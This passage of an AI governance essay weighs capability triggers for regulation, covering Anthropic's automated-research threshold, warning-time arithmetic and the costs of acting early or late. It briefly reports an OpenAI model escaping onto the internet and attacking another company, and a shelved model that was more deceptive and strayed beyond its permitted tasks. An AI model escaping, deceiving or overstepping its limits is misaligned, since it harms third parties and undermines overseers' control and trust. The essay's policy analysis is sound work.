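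Once AI meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and outside review of its findings. None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop training. It commits to delaying development only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and it does not.

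### Did Anthropic cross the line?

Most of the judgements below come from Zinner's comparison of company documents. The February judgement comes from the policy's web page, where Anthropic (2026) discussed an earlier, lower threshold for automated research.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 is below the earlier threshold, but ruling this out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
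| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company has met it, judging by the future models it expects |

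The disagreement about July was small. METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of the required doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called a crossing plausible, but according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned against it. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, disagreed in November, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because its range extends well below two.

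Anthropic's decision of 10 November relied on expectations, as its definition allows, so a forecast set off the capability trigger. This is reasonable, because if the company waited until benchmark scores proved that progress had doubled, the safeguards would start months after the research they were supposed to cover. But outsiders can check this forecast less easily than the Metaculus median, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

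Zinner also found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If the next stage of a government's plan had depended on this threshold, officials would have had to read an amended share prospectus to learn that the stage should begin.

### How much warning a trigger gives

A trigger is useful only if the response is ready before AI reaches the dangerous level:

time to measure + time to decide + time to respond < doublings from trigger to danger × doubling time

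Suppose a government starts work on a licensing law when AI can do tasks that take a person a working week (40 hours), and wants licences in force before AI can do tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). The task length AI can handle doubles log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6 times between those two points. The government has 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or 39 months if each takes seven, as METR originally estimated.

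The European Union's AI Act took about 39 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. A law that took equally long would come into force just as AI reached year-long tasks on the slow trend, but 19 months after that point on the fast trend. Most of its rules might not apply even then. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but changes agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

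The same condition shows how early the trigger has to be for a given response:

trigger = 2,000 hours ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

| Response takes | Trigger if tasks double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,120 hours | 1,490 hours |
| 12 months | 200 hours | 610 hours |
| 39 months | 1.1 hours | 42 hours |

The doubling time makes little difference for a company that can respond in three months, but it changes the trigger by a factor of almost 40 for a legislature that needs 39 months. Planners who trusted the seven-month estimate would have chosen a trigger of about 42 hours, which the best public models had not reached by November 2026. On the faster trend, they needed a trigger of about one hour, which AI had already reached by March 2025, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty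 and colleagues, 2026). So planners still need a good forecast of how fast AI will improve.

Anthropic's policy once included a safety margin of this kind. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a threshold. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites growth of 12 to 15 times a year in effective compute, at which a sixfold margin lasts eight or nine months. If the same growth took six months instead of a year, the margin would last about four months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be.

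The pace after the trigger is also the hardest part of the forecast for experts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that METR's findings had greatly strengthened his belief that AI will soon automate AI research, but had less effect on his view of whether progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Anthropic's twofold speed-up is evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not yet cancel out AI's help, but the shortage could still become severe later.

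A legislature can gain time by passing a law years before the trigger is met, with the trigger written into it. Under the AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer takes on extra duties without another vote. A new law of this kind would still take years to pass, so lawmakers would need some forecast to decide whether to begin now.

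Anthropic also did part of its preparation early, and in this case a calendar deadline made the capability trigger work better. In February 2026 the company set itself a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it finished on 6 October, about five weeks before it declared the research threshold met. The work took seven and a half months, so if Anthropic had waited for the declaration to start and taken as long, it would have finished in late June 2027.

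Governments can also try to slow AI down after the trigger. Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, apart from safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days for all companies, with extensions if a qualified agency asks for them. If such a rule lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven, the government in the example would again have 39 months. No government has tried this, and a 90-day wait might seriously set back a company that trains a new model every couple of months.

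### When triggers fail

A capability test can become obsolete while the trigger based on it is still in force. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often saturates leading benchmarks within two years of their release, so a score that a government wrote into law in 2027 could be useless by 2029. Companies have started to act when their tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a new model. This is safer than waiting for proof, but it means that a weak test can set off the trigger even if the model lacks the capability.

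The wording of a threshold can cause the same kind of doubt. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from the company's systems onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for hacking, not Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. The same article included the view that a model might have to show a more serious ability to count as Critical, such as taking control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that by August the company had preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might be Critical.

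A government that tests only released products will also be late to notice that AI has passed the test, because a company's strongest models may be unreleased, as Anthropic's were when METR studied them. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research, but the company makes that decision itself. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for having no outside evaluator in its self-improvement tests of GPT-5.5, although its tests for biological and hacking risks had one.

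Companies can also change their commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, says the idea was that a company would hurry to build safeguards if, under its own policy, it was unsafe to train stronger AI without them. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required adequate safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February, two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold.

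Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. This argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about the limits is better than a promise the company won't keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

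Such promises are harder to keep at the research threshold than at the others. A company loses little by refusing to help with bioweapons, but it is trying to make AI research faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI improves AI.

Companies sometimes hold back a model when a test goes badly. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI gave up a major product launch in a very competitive market, which suggests that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But it also had a commercial reason to hold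 the model back, since customers don't want a deceptive model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Under a capability trigger, a company would have to hold back a model that works very well, perhaps for years.

Anthropic's latest delay was also short. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On METR's fast trend, the length of tasks AI can manage grows by about 30% in six weeks. The delay helps Anthropic's security team, but it does very little for a government that needs 20 months to respond.

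### The costs of acting early or late

A government can allow for slow responses by setting a very low trigger, but it may then regulate AI that isn't dangerous. CFG warns that the AI Act may be premature, will be difficult to amend, and could commit the EU to rules that don't fit the way AI develops. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's speed limit would let the biggest companies write the rules and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

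How early to act depends on how these costs compare with the costs of being late. Let E be the cost of having a rule in force for one month before it is needed, and L the cost of not having it for one month after. Putting off the start by another month saves E if the dangerous AI has not arrived by then, and costs L if it has. The best start date is when these balance:

chance that the AI has already arrived = E ÷ (E + L)

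The table applies this to Metaculus forecasters' mid-2026 dates for their harder definition of AGI.

| A month late costs | Start when the chance reaches | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much as a month early | 25% | March 2028 |
| The same | 50% | November 2030 |
| A third as much | 75% | October 2036 |

Two governments with the same forecast could therefore reasonably start more than eight years apart. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that officials and investors may accept the same forecast but weigh security and innovation differently.

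The formula probably understates the harm of acting late. It treats every month of delay as equally harmful, but if a hostile state steals a dangerous model in the first month, starting the rule in the second won't undo the theft. Starting a rule too early is usually easier to correct. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, although companies that had already prepared for August 2026 could not recover what they had spent.

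The costs also differ between parts of the same stage. Requiring companies to keep records of how they use AI in their own research costs little, so E is small and the government should start well before the danger is likely. Requiring a licence for every large training run costs much more, so it needs a later or more certain trigger. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in innovation regardless of when they expect transformative AI. For security, they recommend asking whether each new capability gives attackers an advantage over defenders. An AI that finds software flaws may be much less dangerous if most companies have already used it to fix their own software.
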